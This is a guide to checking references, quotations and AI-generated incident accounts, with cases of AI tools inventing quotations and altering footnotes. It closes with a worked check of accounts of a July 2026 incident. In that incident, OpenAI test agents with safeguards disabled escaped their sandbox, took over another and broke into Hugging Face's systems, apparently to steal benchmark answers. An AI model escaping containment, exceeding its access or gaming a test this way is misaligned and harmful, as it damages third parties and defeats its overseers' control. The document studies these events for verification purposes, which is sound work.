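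ENISA admitted the errors to Der Spiegel and blamed "human errors". According to heise's English version, the agency had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports* adds that the agency said the AI editing had accidentally altered the links and the core content was still valid. The osna.fm article is a weak source because it first credits the discovery to an internal investigation, then describes the university's researchers finding the errors.

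If the explanation is right, heise's description "fabricated sources" is too strong for at least some of the footnotes, because their sources exist and only the addresses are wrong. The APT29 address would fit this explanation. Microsoft did publish a post about the group's phishing campaign, and a model making the group's name consistent throughout the text could have changed it in the address too. But outsiders can't tell an altered link from an invented one without the draft from before the AI edit.

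ENISA has since corrected both reports. The log on the last page of the larger one has entries for December 2025 and January 2026, both reading "References edited". Two footnotes in the passage on APT29 now give a Microsoft address that contains "midnight-blizzard". ENISA doesn't list the footnotes that changed, so anyone who relied on the October version has to compare every footnote. For the other report, ENISA (2025) added a notice on 9 January 2026 that it had corrected "some broken links and typos". ENISA doesn't mention AI in the log or the notice.

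ENISA adopted an AI policy in April 2026. The public version (ENISA, 2026) requires people to verify references and footnotes before publication and to acknowledge any use of AI. It also bans using AI to draft significant portions of public documents.

ENISA missed a check that takes little time. Opening all 492 links would take about 80 minutes at ten seconds each. Opening 50 chosen at random would give a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 26 bad footnotes.

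CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that at least 6 of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. In the United States, a government health report cited studies that didn't exist, and dozens of its footnotes contained a marker left by OpenAI's software.

### Four questions about a reference

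1. **Does the source exist?** Open the link. If it is dead, search for the title and try a web archive before calling the source invented.
2. **Is it the source described?** Compare the author, title, publisher and date with those in the reference.
3. **Does it support the sentence?** Find the passage and compare it with the claim, including the parties, numbers and qualifiers.
4. **Is it first-hand?** If the page is repeating someone else's finding, follow it back to whoever made the finding.

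A working link shows only that the cited page exists, and sometimes not even that, because some websites redirect dead addresses to their home page. ENISA (2026) states that all references in that year's edition of its survey were accessible at the time of publication. That is an improvement on 2025, but an accessible page can have nothing to do with the sentence that cites it.

The largest recent count of bad references also covers only whether the references exist. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues. They found more than 4,000 fabricated references among 97 million. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 did. Topaz thinks AI explains much of the rise, but he doesn't attribute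 all of the fabricated references to it. He began the audit after an AI tool he was using to polish a paper inserted a fabricated source without his knowledge. ENISA says something similar happened to its links.

Links to existing pages that don't support the claim appear to be a much more common problem in AI answers. They count towards the 31% of answers with significant sourcing problems in the public broadcasters' 2025 test. One bad link among five can be enough to put an answer in that group, so the share of bad links is probably lower. The figure also isn't directly comparable with Topaz's, which comes from published papers. Still, a model with a search tool has a list of real addresses and little need to invent one, though it can attach an address to the wrong sentence.

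Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that Futurism found an article on the website Space Daily that began with a leftover line of AI output. According to that line, the article would be written with "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks to real, verified URLs". Links added to fill a quota may all work, but the number of links is not evidence that the article is accurate.

### Real pages under the wrong sentence

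ENISA's corrected survey still has references that seem to belong elsewhere. The addresses alone are enough to raise doubts about these:

| What the report describes | What the footnote's address points to |
|---|---|
| A police operation in May 2025 against seven malware families | A news story about an arrest in Moldova |
| The takedown, on 27 May 2025, of a group that helped malware evade antivirus programs | A Microsoft blog post dated 21 May 2025 |
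| APT29's phishing emails about wine tastings | A security firm's post about attacks on Microsoft's device-code logins |
| A campaign with "9 300 confirmed infections" by password-stealing malware | A news story with "infects-9300-sites" in its address |

The Microsoft post can't be a report of the takedown, because it is dated six days before it. Its address would fit the previous sentence, which is about a different operation that Microsoft took part in. The story about Moldova also appears a few footnotes later, under a sentence about that arrest. These look like real sources in the wrong place. In the paragraphs on police operations from October 2024 onwards, 4 of the 11 footnotes have addresses that don't match their sentences. This part of the report is unusually bad, so the rate shouldn't be applied to the whole report, and people misplace footnotes too. But the mismatches remained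 after two rounds of corrections, and software that checks only for dead links would miss any whose page still loads.

The last row of the table shows a subtler problem. The source appears to be the right one, but the 9,300 in its headline is the number of infected websites. A reader of ENISA's sentence could easily take it as the number of people whose passwords the malware stole. The two numbers could be very different, because one infected website can reach thousands of visitors or none.

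Readers can use the web addresses in footnotes to decide which sources to open first. An address is only a hint, since a page can contain more than its title suggests, but a mismatch in topic or date takes a few seconds to spot, even in a language the reader doesn't know. For example, Bakatsis's November report supports a sentence about attacks on *provincial* websites with a page from vid.gov.lv, the site of Latvia's State Revenue Service, which is a national body.

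Most of ENISA's footnotes are bare URLs, which makes them harder to check. If a bare URL is dead or altered, the reader can search only for the words in it. With an author, title and date, the reader can usually find a page that has moved, and can notice when a working link leads to something else.

### When a first-hand source isn't enough

Bakatsis cites four Telegram posts by NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group, as sources for attacks on government websites in Italy, Sweden, Latvia and Germany. He calls the event a "claimed attack" in two of the footnotes and an attack in the other two. Like a criminal gang's post about stolen files, these posts show only that the group made the claim. Evidence that the websites went down has to come from their owners or from independent monitoring.

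Second-hand sources also differ on ENISA's footnotes, though they seem to describe the same count. heise reports 26 *incorrect* footnotes, osna.fm reports *broken links* in nearly 5% of footnotes, and hatr reports that 5% of links lead to an error page. (26 of 492 is 5.3%.) If the researchers counted only dead links, the number of wrong footnotes was higher, because they would have left out working links to the wrong page. Their own list of the 26 would show which kinds of error they counted.

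### Checking a quotation

In spring 2026 The New York Times printed a remark that Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, had never made. The article quoted him as calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech and saying they should "resign their seats tonight". On 1 May, more than two weeks after publication, the paper explained in an editors' note that an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Tobitt reproduces the note and both versions of the remark.

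In the real quotation, from a speech in April, Poilievre said that if a member switches parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". This is milder than the printed version, which had him demanding that the members resign at once.

In the Ars Technica case, a reporter lost track of which words in his notes were ChatGPT's. Here the tool itself supplied the quotation marks. A writer therefore can't treat quotation marks in a model's output as a sign that it copied the words from somewhere. Checking takes four steps:

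1. **Words.** Search the original document for a run of four to six distinctive words. Do this for the beginning, middle and end of the quotation, because a model can continue a real sentence with invented words, as in one of the quotations in Rosenbaum's book. If a search fails, try a shorter run, since line breaks and different apostrophes can hide a match. For a speech, use a transcript and check doubtful words against the recording.
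2. **Speaker.** Find out who says the words in the original. It may be the author, someone the author quotes, or an opponent whose view the author goes on to reject.
3. **Date.** Check when the person said it and whether they have changed their position since.
4. **Context.** Read at least the paragraph around it, and the question if it was an answer.

Checking a quotation requires opening the original, because a web search may find only copies of a false quotation. In the Poilievre case, searching the March speech for "turncoats" would have shown that the word wasn't in it.

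The speaker also has to be a real person with the stated job. News outlets, including Forbes and Vice, quoted an art therapist called Dr Eleni Nicolaou more than 30 times in 2026. Tobitt reports that a service connecting journalists with experts removed her profile after finding that her details were false. A search for her practice would have failed, although a search for her exact words would have succeeded because somebody did send them to the journalists. When an incident account quotes "a security researcher" from an unfamiliar firm, the person and the job need to be checked as well as the words.

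A quotation can mislead even when every word is genuine. Suppose Ellery, the consultancy investigating the invented break-in at Alder Dental, writes, "We found no evidence that the intruder copied files from the second server." An account quotes Ellery as finding "no evidence that the intruder copied files". The quoted words are accurate and correctly attributed, but the intruder may have copied up to 40,000 files from the *first* server, and a patient who reads the shortened version will think that her records are safe. Quotations that end before the source's sentence does, or that contain an ellipsis, are therefore worth checking.

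### Paraphrases in quotation marks

Even a fair paraphrase is a false quotation if it appears in quotation marks. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC and chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise reports, then wrote blog posts from the summaries. An NRC journalist found quotations that he couldn't verify in 15 of 53 posts. Vandermeersch admitted that he had put words into people's mouths and should have presented them as paraphrases.

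If the exact words aren't in the original, a writer can remove the quotation marks, but only after checking that the original supports the paraphrase. Without quotation marks, the "turncoats" remark would still have been wrong, because the article would still have said that Poilievre called for immediate resignations, which is not what he proposed in the April speech.

Sometimes a quotation has no original to check it against. The Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from one of its earlier articles, but the tool never received the article and made up results. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations. A quotation with no named source document should therefore be removed from the account until someone finds one.

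### Translated quotations

An exact-word search doesn't work across languages. One of the researchers who examined ENISA's footnotes, Christian Dietrich, made a remark about how easy the errors were to find. It exists in at least four versions:

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| heise's German article, *EU-Cyberagentur nutzt heimlich KI für Berichte* | "Man hätte nur einmal draufklicken müssen" |
| heise, in English | "All it would have taken was one click." |
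| hatr, who credits "one of the researchers" | "You just had to click once" |
| osna.fm | "Someone would have only needed to click once to identify these issues" |

A literal translation of the German is "One would only have had to click on it once". The first two English versions are fair, but the third adds a purpose, "to identify these issues", that isn't in the German. All three are in quotation marks, though Dietrich probably spoke German. Journalists normally present translated quotes this way, but an account should say that the quote is translated. Tobitt does so for a statement by Berlingske's editor, noting "quotes translated by Google".

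A reader can check a translated quotation by comparing its meaning with the original text, with help from a fluent speaker if the wording matters. Small words that mark doubt need particular care. heise's German article says that 26 footnotes "sollen … falsch gewesen sein", meaning they *are said to have been* wrong. The English version says they "were incorrect" and signals doubt only through the phrase "according to Der Spiegel magazine", which a later summary could easily drop.

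Quotations can also change when they are translated into another language and back. ENISA publishes its reports in English and may well have answered Der Spiegel in English. heise reported the answer in German and then translated its own article "with technical assistance". The English phrase "minor editorial revisions" could be ENISA's own wording or a translation of a translation. osna.fm prints the same three words, but it relies on the same Der Spiegel story and may have translated them too. Until someone finds ENISA's original statement, the safe course is to attribute the phrase to heise's English version, or to write without quotation marks that ENISA described its use of AI as minor editing.

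## Checking with software and AI models

At four minutes a claim, checking 40 claims by hand takes more than two and a half hours. An AI model can do it in minutes for less than a dollar, but it makes mistakes, including some of the same ones models make when drafting.

### The four steps

Most automatic fact-checkers work in roughly the same way. Suppose an account of the fictional break-in at Alder Dental includes "Alder hired Ellery after it learned of the theft on 3 June."

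1. **Split.** The program divides the sentence into claims, such as "Alder hired Ellery" and "It learned of the theft on 3 June". This is the same task as splitting an account by hand.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** It replaces "it" with a name, here "Alder".
3. **Retrieve evidence.** It searches a set of documents, or the web, for passages about Alder and the theft.
4. **Judge support.** A language model compares the claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or undecided.

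*FActScore* (2023) applied this method to long texts written by models. Its score is the share of claims that a chosen source supports, so a text with 36 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.9. Omissions don't lower the score. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the method's assumptions, including that every claim matters equally and that passages in the source never conflict. Neither assumption holds for a security incident, because a wrong instruction matters more than a wrong street name, and sources can conflict, as SonicWall's September and October notices do.

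SAFE (2024), a system from Google DeepMind, replaced the fixed source with Google Search. It checks each claim against the short extracts that the search returns.

### How accurate the checkers are

Checking whether a document supports a statement is easiest when someone has already found the right document. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 13 checkers on 1,749 statements from 14 existing benchmarks, each paired with a document. They first examined by hand 344 cases where models had disagreed with the human label. The label was wrong in 117 of them, and careful readers could disagree in another 159, together about 16% of the collection. After the clean-up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76 to 86 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

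In a more recent test, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026), who work for the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, gave GPT-6 Astra 495 claims with their evidence. The model passed 28 of the 198 claims that people had labelled unsupported (14%), and the paper's figures imply that it rejected 79 of the 297 labelled supported (27%). Some of these mistakes are probably errors in the labels, because the claims came from 11 of the benchmarks that Seo and colleagues had found faulty. The model also did little reasoning before it answered. A higher effort setting lowered the share of unsupported claims it passed only from 14% to 13%, but the instructions still told it not to write out any reasoning. A checker without that restriction might do better.

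Accuracy falls when the model has to find the evidence within longer texts. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), researchers collected answers by language models to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three annotators checked each claim against web pages from approved publishers. The researchers then had models judge 1,738 of the claims with different amounts of help:

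| What the model received with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Random guessing would score 0.31 and a perfect checker 1. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Seo and colleagues, because the models here chose between three labels instead of two. In the last row, the extracts included the deciding passage whenever the annotators had cited one. A real search can miss that passage, so scores would probably be lower with one.

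Sonnet 5 was also less accurate on the most important claims. With the long extract, it correctly judged only 67% of the claims that directly answered the question, compared with 77% of the supplementary claims.

Checkers that read whole documents do better than SAFE on difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about each one. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on a benchmark of claims from AI-written research reports. The comparison may favour the new agent, because the researchers used agents' arguments to correct the benchmark's labels.

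### Where each step fails

Splitting an answer into claims causes the fewest problems. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split from longer answers. Only one misstated the original, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. But a claim can make sense on its own and still have the wrong name in it. If the program replaces "it" with "Ellery" in the example above, it will then check when Ellery learned of the theft, a claim the account doesn't make.

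Retrieved evidence can make a model less accurate at checking facts. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that replacing the retrieved evidence with the right evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On climate claims from social media, two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 were less accurate with evidence from a keyword search than with no evidence at all. The researchers conclude that poor evidence misled the models. Supplying more text doesn't fix the problem. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the input gets longer and depends on where the evidence appears in the input.

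The most serious failures for incident accounts happen in the last step, when a passage seems to support a claim but is about another party. Suppose the account states that Brightrack notified patients on 26 June, and the program retrieves this passage: "On 26 June, the company notified patients whose files were on Brightrack's servers." The date, the act and Brightrack's name all match. But the passage comes from Alder's notice, so "the company" is Alder, and a checker given only the extract cannot detect this.

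Incomplete names are a known difficulty. The largest group of ambiguous cases in Seo and colleagues' study (38%) included documents that leave out part of a name or refer to something only indirectly. The documents themselves may also be wrong about the party. A summary in Today's General Counsel applied Mandiant's finding about the SonicWall theft to the attack on Marquis, and a checker that retrieved this summary could mark the misattribution as supported.

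An outdated source causes a similar failure. A checker that retrieved Singapore's September alert would correctly report that the alert supports SonicWall's old 5% figure, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the figure is true. Huang and colleagues warn that a cited source may support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen.

Because facts change, Niwa and colleagues tied each label to a date and gave the models that date. Giving the date made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Sonnet 5. The pages in this test were current on the date given, so the result doesn't show whether a model would notice an outdated page. Until someone tests that, a reader should make sure the checker has the latest version of each document.

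Seeing the whole draft can also make a model more likely to call a claim supported. When Niwa and colleagues showed LLM-jp-4 the full answer along with the claim and the deciding passage, the share of claims it called supported rose from 54% to 93%. The three other small open models had the same bias, but the two commercial models changed much less. Giving the checker only the claim and the source avoids this influence and takes no extra work.

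### What the flags mean

A checker's catch rate alone doesn't tell a reader how far to trust its results. Suppose an account has 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and the checker catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the true claims. On average:

- It flags 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 wrong claims and 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 true ones, or 5.4 in all. Two thirds of the flags are right.
- It passes the other 34.6 claims, of which 0.4 are wrong, or about 1%.

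The table compares this with a checker that catches only 60% of errors, and with one that has the rates GPT-6 Astra had in the test by Do Rosario and Atef:

| | Catches 90%, flags 5% of true claims | Catches 60%, flags 5% | Catches 86%, flags 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 5.4 | 4.2 | 13.0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 57% | 26% |
| Share of passed claims that are wrong | 1.2% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
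| Chance that at least one error passes | 34% | 87% | 46% |

The last row assumes that the checker catches each error independently of the others. Even the best of the three checkers has about a one in three chance of missing at least one error. If the missed error is the instruction to change stored passwords, it matters little that 99% of the passed claims are right.

Most of the third checker's flags are false alarms. A reader would have to look into 13 claims to find three or four errors, and might start ignoring the flags. Checking the flagged claims is still worthwhile, because it takes about a third as long as checking all 40.

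These results also depend on how many of the claims were unsupported before checking. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, 11% of the claims that Astra passed were unsupported, compared with 2% here. Their rate was higher because 40% of all the claims in their test were unsupported, compared with 10% here. A pass from the same checker is therefore weaker evidence when more of an account's claims are unsupported.

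### When the checker makes the same mistake

A model is poorly suited to finding errors in its own draft. If stories about clinics usually involve ransomware and the model therefore wrote that Alder suffered a ransomware attack, it is likely to miss the error when asked to check the sentence from memory. Starting a new session removes the draft from the model's input but doesn't change what it learned in training.

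Adding a second model helps less than it would if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Do Rosario and Atef ran the same 495 claims through Jev, a much cheaper checker that returns only a verdict. Astra passed 28 of the 198 unsupported claims and Jev passed 46. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have passed the same unsupported claim about 28 × 46 ÷ 198 = 6.5 times, but they did so 24 times. A reader who ran Jev after Astra would have caught only 4 of the 28 claims that Astra missed. Wrong labels may explain some of the overlap, because when a supported claim is labeled unsupported, two checkers that correctly pass it both appear to fail.

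Two checkers can also agree because they read the same pages. If both search the web for the extent of the SonicWall theft, both may open the Singapore alert and confirm the 5% figure, but the alert is still only one source. The best way to avoid this is to turn off search and supply the primary record, in this case SonicWall's current advisory.

### Confident verdicts and human judgement

People often don't overrule a checker, even though they usually can. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, had 80 crowdworkers judge claims with help from either a model's explanations or search results. People using explanations were faster than those using search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this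 over-reliance, though they still did no significantly better than with search results. Adding an explanation to the search results didn't help either.

Specialists who had time to weigh the evidence benefited more from AI verdicts. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level experts were checking in their own fields. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Over four rounds, they then compared an agent's verdict and evidence with the existing ones and decided which case was stronger, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again, since no group repeated the task without the agents. About four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the low starting score suggests that the experts had accepted many false statements.

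The two studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why one group did better. A plausible reason is that the experts had to compare evidence, while the crowdworkers could simply accept an explanation.

### Asking for the passage

A safer way to use a model is to have it find evidence and leave the verdict to a person. The reader supplies the current source document and a list of claims, with an instruction such as this:

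> For each claim, copy the passage that supports it, word for word, and give the heading it appears under. Then copy any passage that contradicts or limits the claim. If you find none, write "none". Do not say whether the claim is true.

The reader then does four things for each claim:

1. Search the document for a few words of the passage. If they aren't there, the model has altered or invented it.
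2. Read the paragraph around it, and the next one.
3. Check that the passage is about the same party, act and object, and that the document is the latest version.
4. Decide whether it supports the claim.

For example, a draft might claim that customers who install Corvane 7.4 don't need to do anything else. The model returns "Version 7.4 fixes the flaw." The reader finds this sentence in Corvane's advisory, reads on, and sees that the next one tells customers to change any passwords stored in the program. The model copied the sentence correctly but missed that instruction.

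The answer "none" means only that the model didn't find a passage. For an important claim, the reader should search the document before deciding that it contains no relevant passage.

Finding and reading each passage takes longer than reading a list of verdicts. But if each one takes a minute, 40 claims take 40 minutes, about a quarter of the time for a full check by hand. The model's mistakes are also easier to see, because a search won't find an invented passage, and a passage about the wrong company usually looks wrong in context.

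### Reports built from logged evidence

Another approach is to restrict what the model can write. *DeepFaith*, from July 2026, describes a system that writes incident reports from the output of an automated defence program. That program monitors a network, estimates which stage an attack has reached and chooses a response. Its output includes the estimate, the key events with their times, and the reason for the response.

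Software turns this material into labelled text fields, and a language model writes a short report from them. The software then splits the report into claims and searches the evidence for a match to each one. If it finds matches for fewer than 80%, the model must rewrite the report.

Phan and colleagues tested the system on simulated attacks in a laboratory network, using LLaMA-2-13B, an old and fairly small model. The evidence supported 92% of the claims in its reports, compared with 68% when the same model wrote without the structured fields and the check. In an analysis of 200 reports, the rate of invented events fell from 21.4% to 6.1%, and the rate of timing errors fell from 25.8% to 11.2%. Reports made from fixed templates had an even lower rate of invented events (5.2%) but left out important evidence more often (22.5%).

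Most of the improvement came from giving the model better material. Without the final check, the evidence still supported 86% of the claims. The check also allows a fair number of errors. In the paper's worked example, the software accepts a report with a score of 0.83, so about one claim in six had no match. A report with 40 claims could pass with 8 of them unsupported.

The 92% measures agreement with the defence program, which can be wrong. In the same example, the program gives a 78% probability that the attacker is moving from one computer to another. If the attacker is doing something else, a faithful report will still describe the wrong stage of the attack. The researchers also scored the reports with the same measure that the system uses to reject bad ones, so a separate check by people would be stronger evidence.

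A company could use a simpler version of the idea without building such a system. It could put the number of a log entry beside each sentence in a report, so that a reader can open the entry and compare it with the sentence.

### SANS's guidance on validation

Investigators whose findings may be used in court have stricter rules for AI output. In 2026 the SANS Institute published two frameworks for using AI, one for digital forensics (examining computers and phones for evidence) and one for incident response. They are separate because responders need quick answers to stop an attack, while forensic examiners may have to defend every finding.

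According to Sleuth Kit Labs' *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks*, the forensic framework divides an investigation into six phases and labels each "AI recommended", "AI optional" or "AI never". Triage, which means deciding where to look first, is labeled "AI recommended", while validation is labeled "AI never".

Heather Barnhart, the main author, defends that label in Digital Forensics Now's *The AI Investigative Framework Interview with Heather Barnhart* (2026), even when several models agree. She describes a fire investigation in which a note on a phone seemed to show planning because forensic tools displayed its text beside a creation date eight months before the fire. Barnhart recreated the situation with her own note and concluded that the original could have started as a grocery list, with the incriminating text added later, so the creation date was real but didn't show when that text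 was written.

*Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (2026), a SANS article in The Hacker News, recommends starting with the source file. If an AI tool reports that a suspect visited a website and names the browser's database as its source, the examiner should open the database and confirm the visit independently. A confidence score doesn't replace this step. The article also recommends recording the exact version of any general-purpose model, because a case may reach court years later, when the technology has changed. Barnhart would also keep the prompt that produced each result.

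SANS is also experimenting with a stricter division of work in its Protocol SIFT. A model decides which forensic tools to run and in what order, conventional programs produce all the results, and the investigator interprets them. Barnhart still asks which versions of those programs the system uses and who has validated their output.

The frameworks are expert advice, and none of these sources reports a test of whether this advice reduces errors. Barnhart calls them suggestions and says she doesn't use AI in forensic investigations herself. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 02 2026* (2026) reports that a second phase, covering types of case, is in development.

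An office that checks incident accounts with AI can keep a simpler version of the same record. For each important claim, the record would list the supporting passage, the document's version and date, the model and prompt used to find the passage, and the person who opened the source.

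## A worked check of accounts of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was based on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the open internet. The agents got out through a program that supplied them with software packages, then took over someone else's sandbox, a closed environment for running code. From there they got into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents they were.

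The incident is a good one to practise on because both companies published long accounts and later changed them.

### The record by date

- **16 July.** The first notice was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. It was still assessing the effect on customers and didn't know which model had powered the agents.
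- **21 July.** OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company as naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI later updated the statement. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services.
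- **27 July.** Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a detailed timeline. On 30 July the company corrected what it had written about third parties and softened its description of the datasets. It also corrected the length of the attack.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published a technical report, with a shorter version in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day.
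- **September.** In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It now blamed models that used "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developers didn't want, to solve hard tasks. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company was also notifying other organisations that its models had affected.

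Some details changed without anyone calling the changes corrections. In July OpenAI called the stronger model "pre-release", which suggests that it planned to release the model. In August it described the same model as a research prototype "not intended for release". An account that still uses the July wording matches OpenAI's first statement but is out of date.

### A specimen with eight claims

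This paragraph was made up for the exercise. Nobody published it.

> Anthropic's AI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They worked from an outside sandbox run by the maintainers of the ExploitGym benchmark, after breaching the platform of the cloud company Modal. The agents spent four and a half days inside Hugging Face and carried out 17,600 successful exploits. They reached only five datasets and had no write access. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

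*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* proposes four labels for the state of the evidence:

- **Confirmed:** named evidence supports the statement.
- **Assessed:** a named source gives an interpretation and the evidence for it.
- **Unknown:** the investigation hasn't established the answer.
- **Corrected:** a later, dated statement changes an earlier one.

The labels describe only what the record supports, so a separate column in the table shows whether each account is right. The times are estimates for a reader who searches the documents for keywords.

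| Claim | Right? | What the record supports | Label | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's models made the attack | No | OpenAI's models did | Confirmed | 1 |
| 2. ExploitGym's maintainers ran the outside sandbox | No | A user of a hosting provider ran it | Corrected (who the user was: unknown) | 3 |
| 3. The agents breached Modal's platform | Unsupported | Modal denies it | Assessed | 6 |
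| 4. Four and a half days inside Hugging Face | No | About two and a half days | Corrected | 2 |
| 5. 17,600 successful exploits | No | About 17,600 actions, most of which failed | Confirmed | 4 |
| 6. Only five datasets reached | No | Five customer datasets, plus internal systems | Confirmed | 4 |
| 7. No write access | No | The agents had write permissions | Confirmed | 5 |
| 8. Access cut on 13 July | Yes | The same | Confirmed | 3 |

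That is 28 minutes, plus perhaps ten to find the documents. Reading everything would take far longer, since OpenAI's report has 38 pages and METR's has 91.

OpenAI's admission rules out the claim that **Anthropic's models** were responsible for the intrusion, but an AI drafting an account could easily make this mistake. Simon Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) quotes the ExploitGym paper's results, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came first with 157 successes and GPT-5.5 second with 120. A model drafting from memory might associate the benchmark with Anthropic. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* also mentions a separate Anthropic incident in the same sentence as this one, so a model could confuse the two.

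**The outside sandbox.** According to the corrected timeline summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation, and the outside sandbox was a public code-testing tool hosted by "a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that whoever deployed the tool had labelled it CyberGym, the name of another benchmark. The label could easily lead a writer to blame a benchmark's authors for a copy that someone else had put online.

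The agents could run commands as administrator inside one customer's sandbox on Modal, but that access doesn't by itself amount to control of the platform. Modal has said that neither its platform nor its isolation between customers was compromised. It is well placed to know, but it also has an obvious interest in the answer. The label "assessed" is slightly generous here, because it requires the source to give its evidence. Writing "Modal says its platform was not compromised" would be safer than stating as fact that the platform was or wasn't breached.

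The actions Hugging Face recovered span about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July (4 days, 11 hours and 46 minutes). The agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, on the link-sharing page skybrian-links.exe.xyz, preserves the corrected sentence, "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure".

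An account that starts on 8 July isn't necessarily wrong. OpenAI dates the agents' first internet access to that day, and 02:28 UTC on 9 July was still the evening of 8 July in California.

**17,600 exploits.** The number is right and the noun is wrong. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, puts the exact total at 17,613 *actions*. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same figure:

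3,779 + 1,135 + 7,677 + 3,892 + 1,130 = 17,613

The first two numbers are for 9 and 10 July, so 4,914 of the actions (28%) came before the agents were inside Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes the company saying that most of the 17,600 actions "failed" and "went nowhere". The record contains no count of successful exploits, so a corrected account shouldn't include one.

The claim about **five datasets** drops a qualifier. They were the only *customer content* that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed. OpenAI reports that the agents also ran code on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of keys, but the agents read one item containing 136 keys.

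The contents of the five datasets are less certain than their number. Hugging Face now says only that their names and files "suggest a connection" to benchmark challenges and solutions, so the claim "the agents stole the answers" should be marked as assessed. The illustration in Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* shows the model breaking in "to steal ExploitGym answer keys". This fairly describes the apparent aim but could leave readers thinking the model succeeded.

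**Write access.** The agents had write access, and OpenAI describes one of them using it to publish a malicious dataset on Hugging Face. In its first notice, Hugging Face wrote that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small apps that users host on the site). An account would be wrong to shorten that to "the agents had no write access", because having permission to change something, changing it and sending the change to users are different things. Hugging Face did not find an unauthorised change to its software that had reached users.

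**The intrusion was cut off on 13 July.** The last recovered action is from that day, and Hugging Face describes intervening to stop the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials, OpenAI learned that they had already been revoked. Fortune's timeline has the right day but the wrong actor ("July 13: OpenAI models end the attack"), an error that checking only the date would miss.

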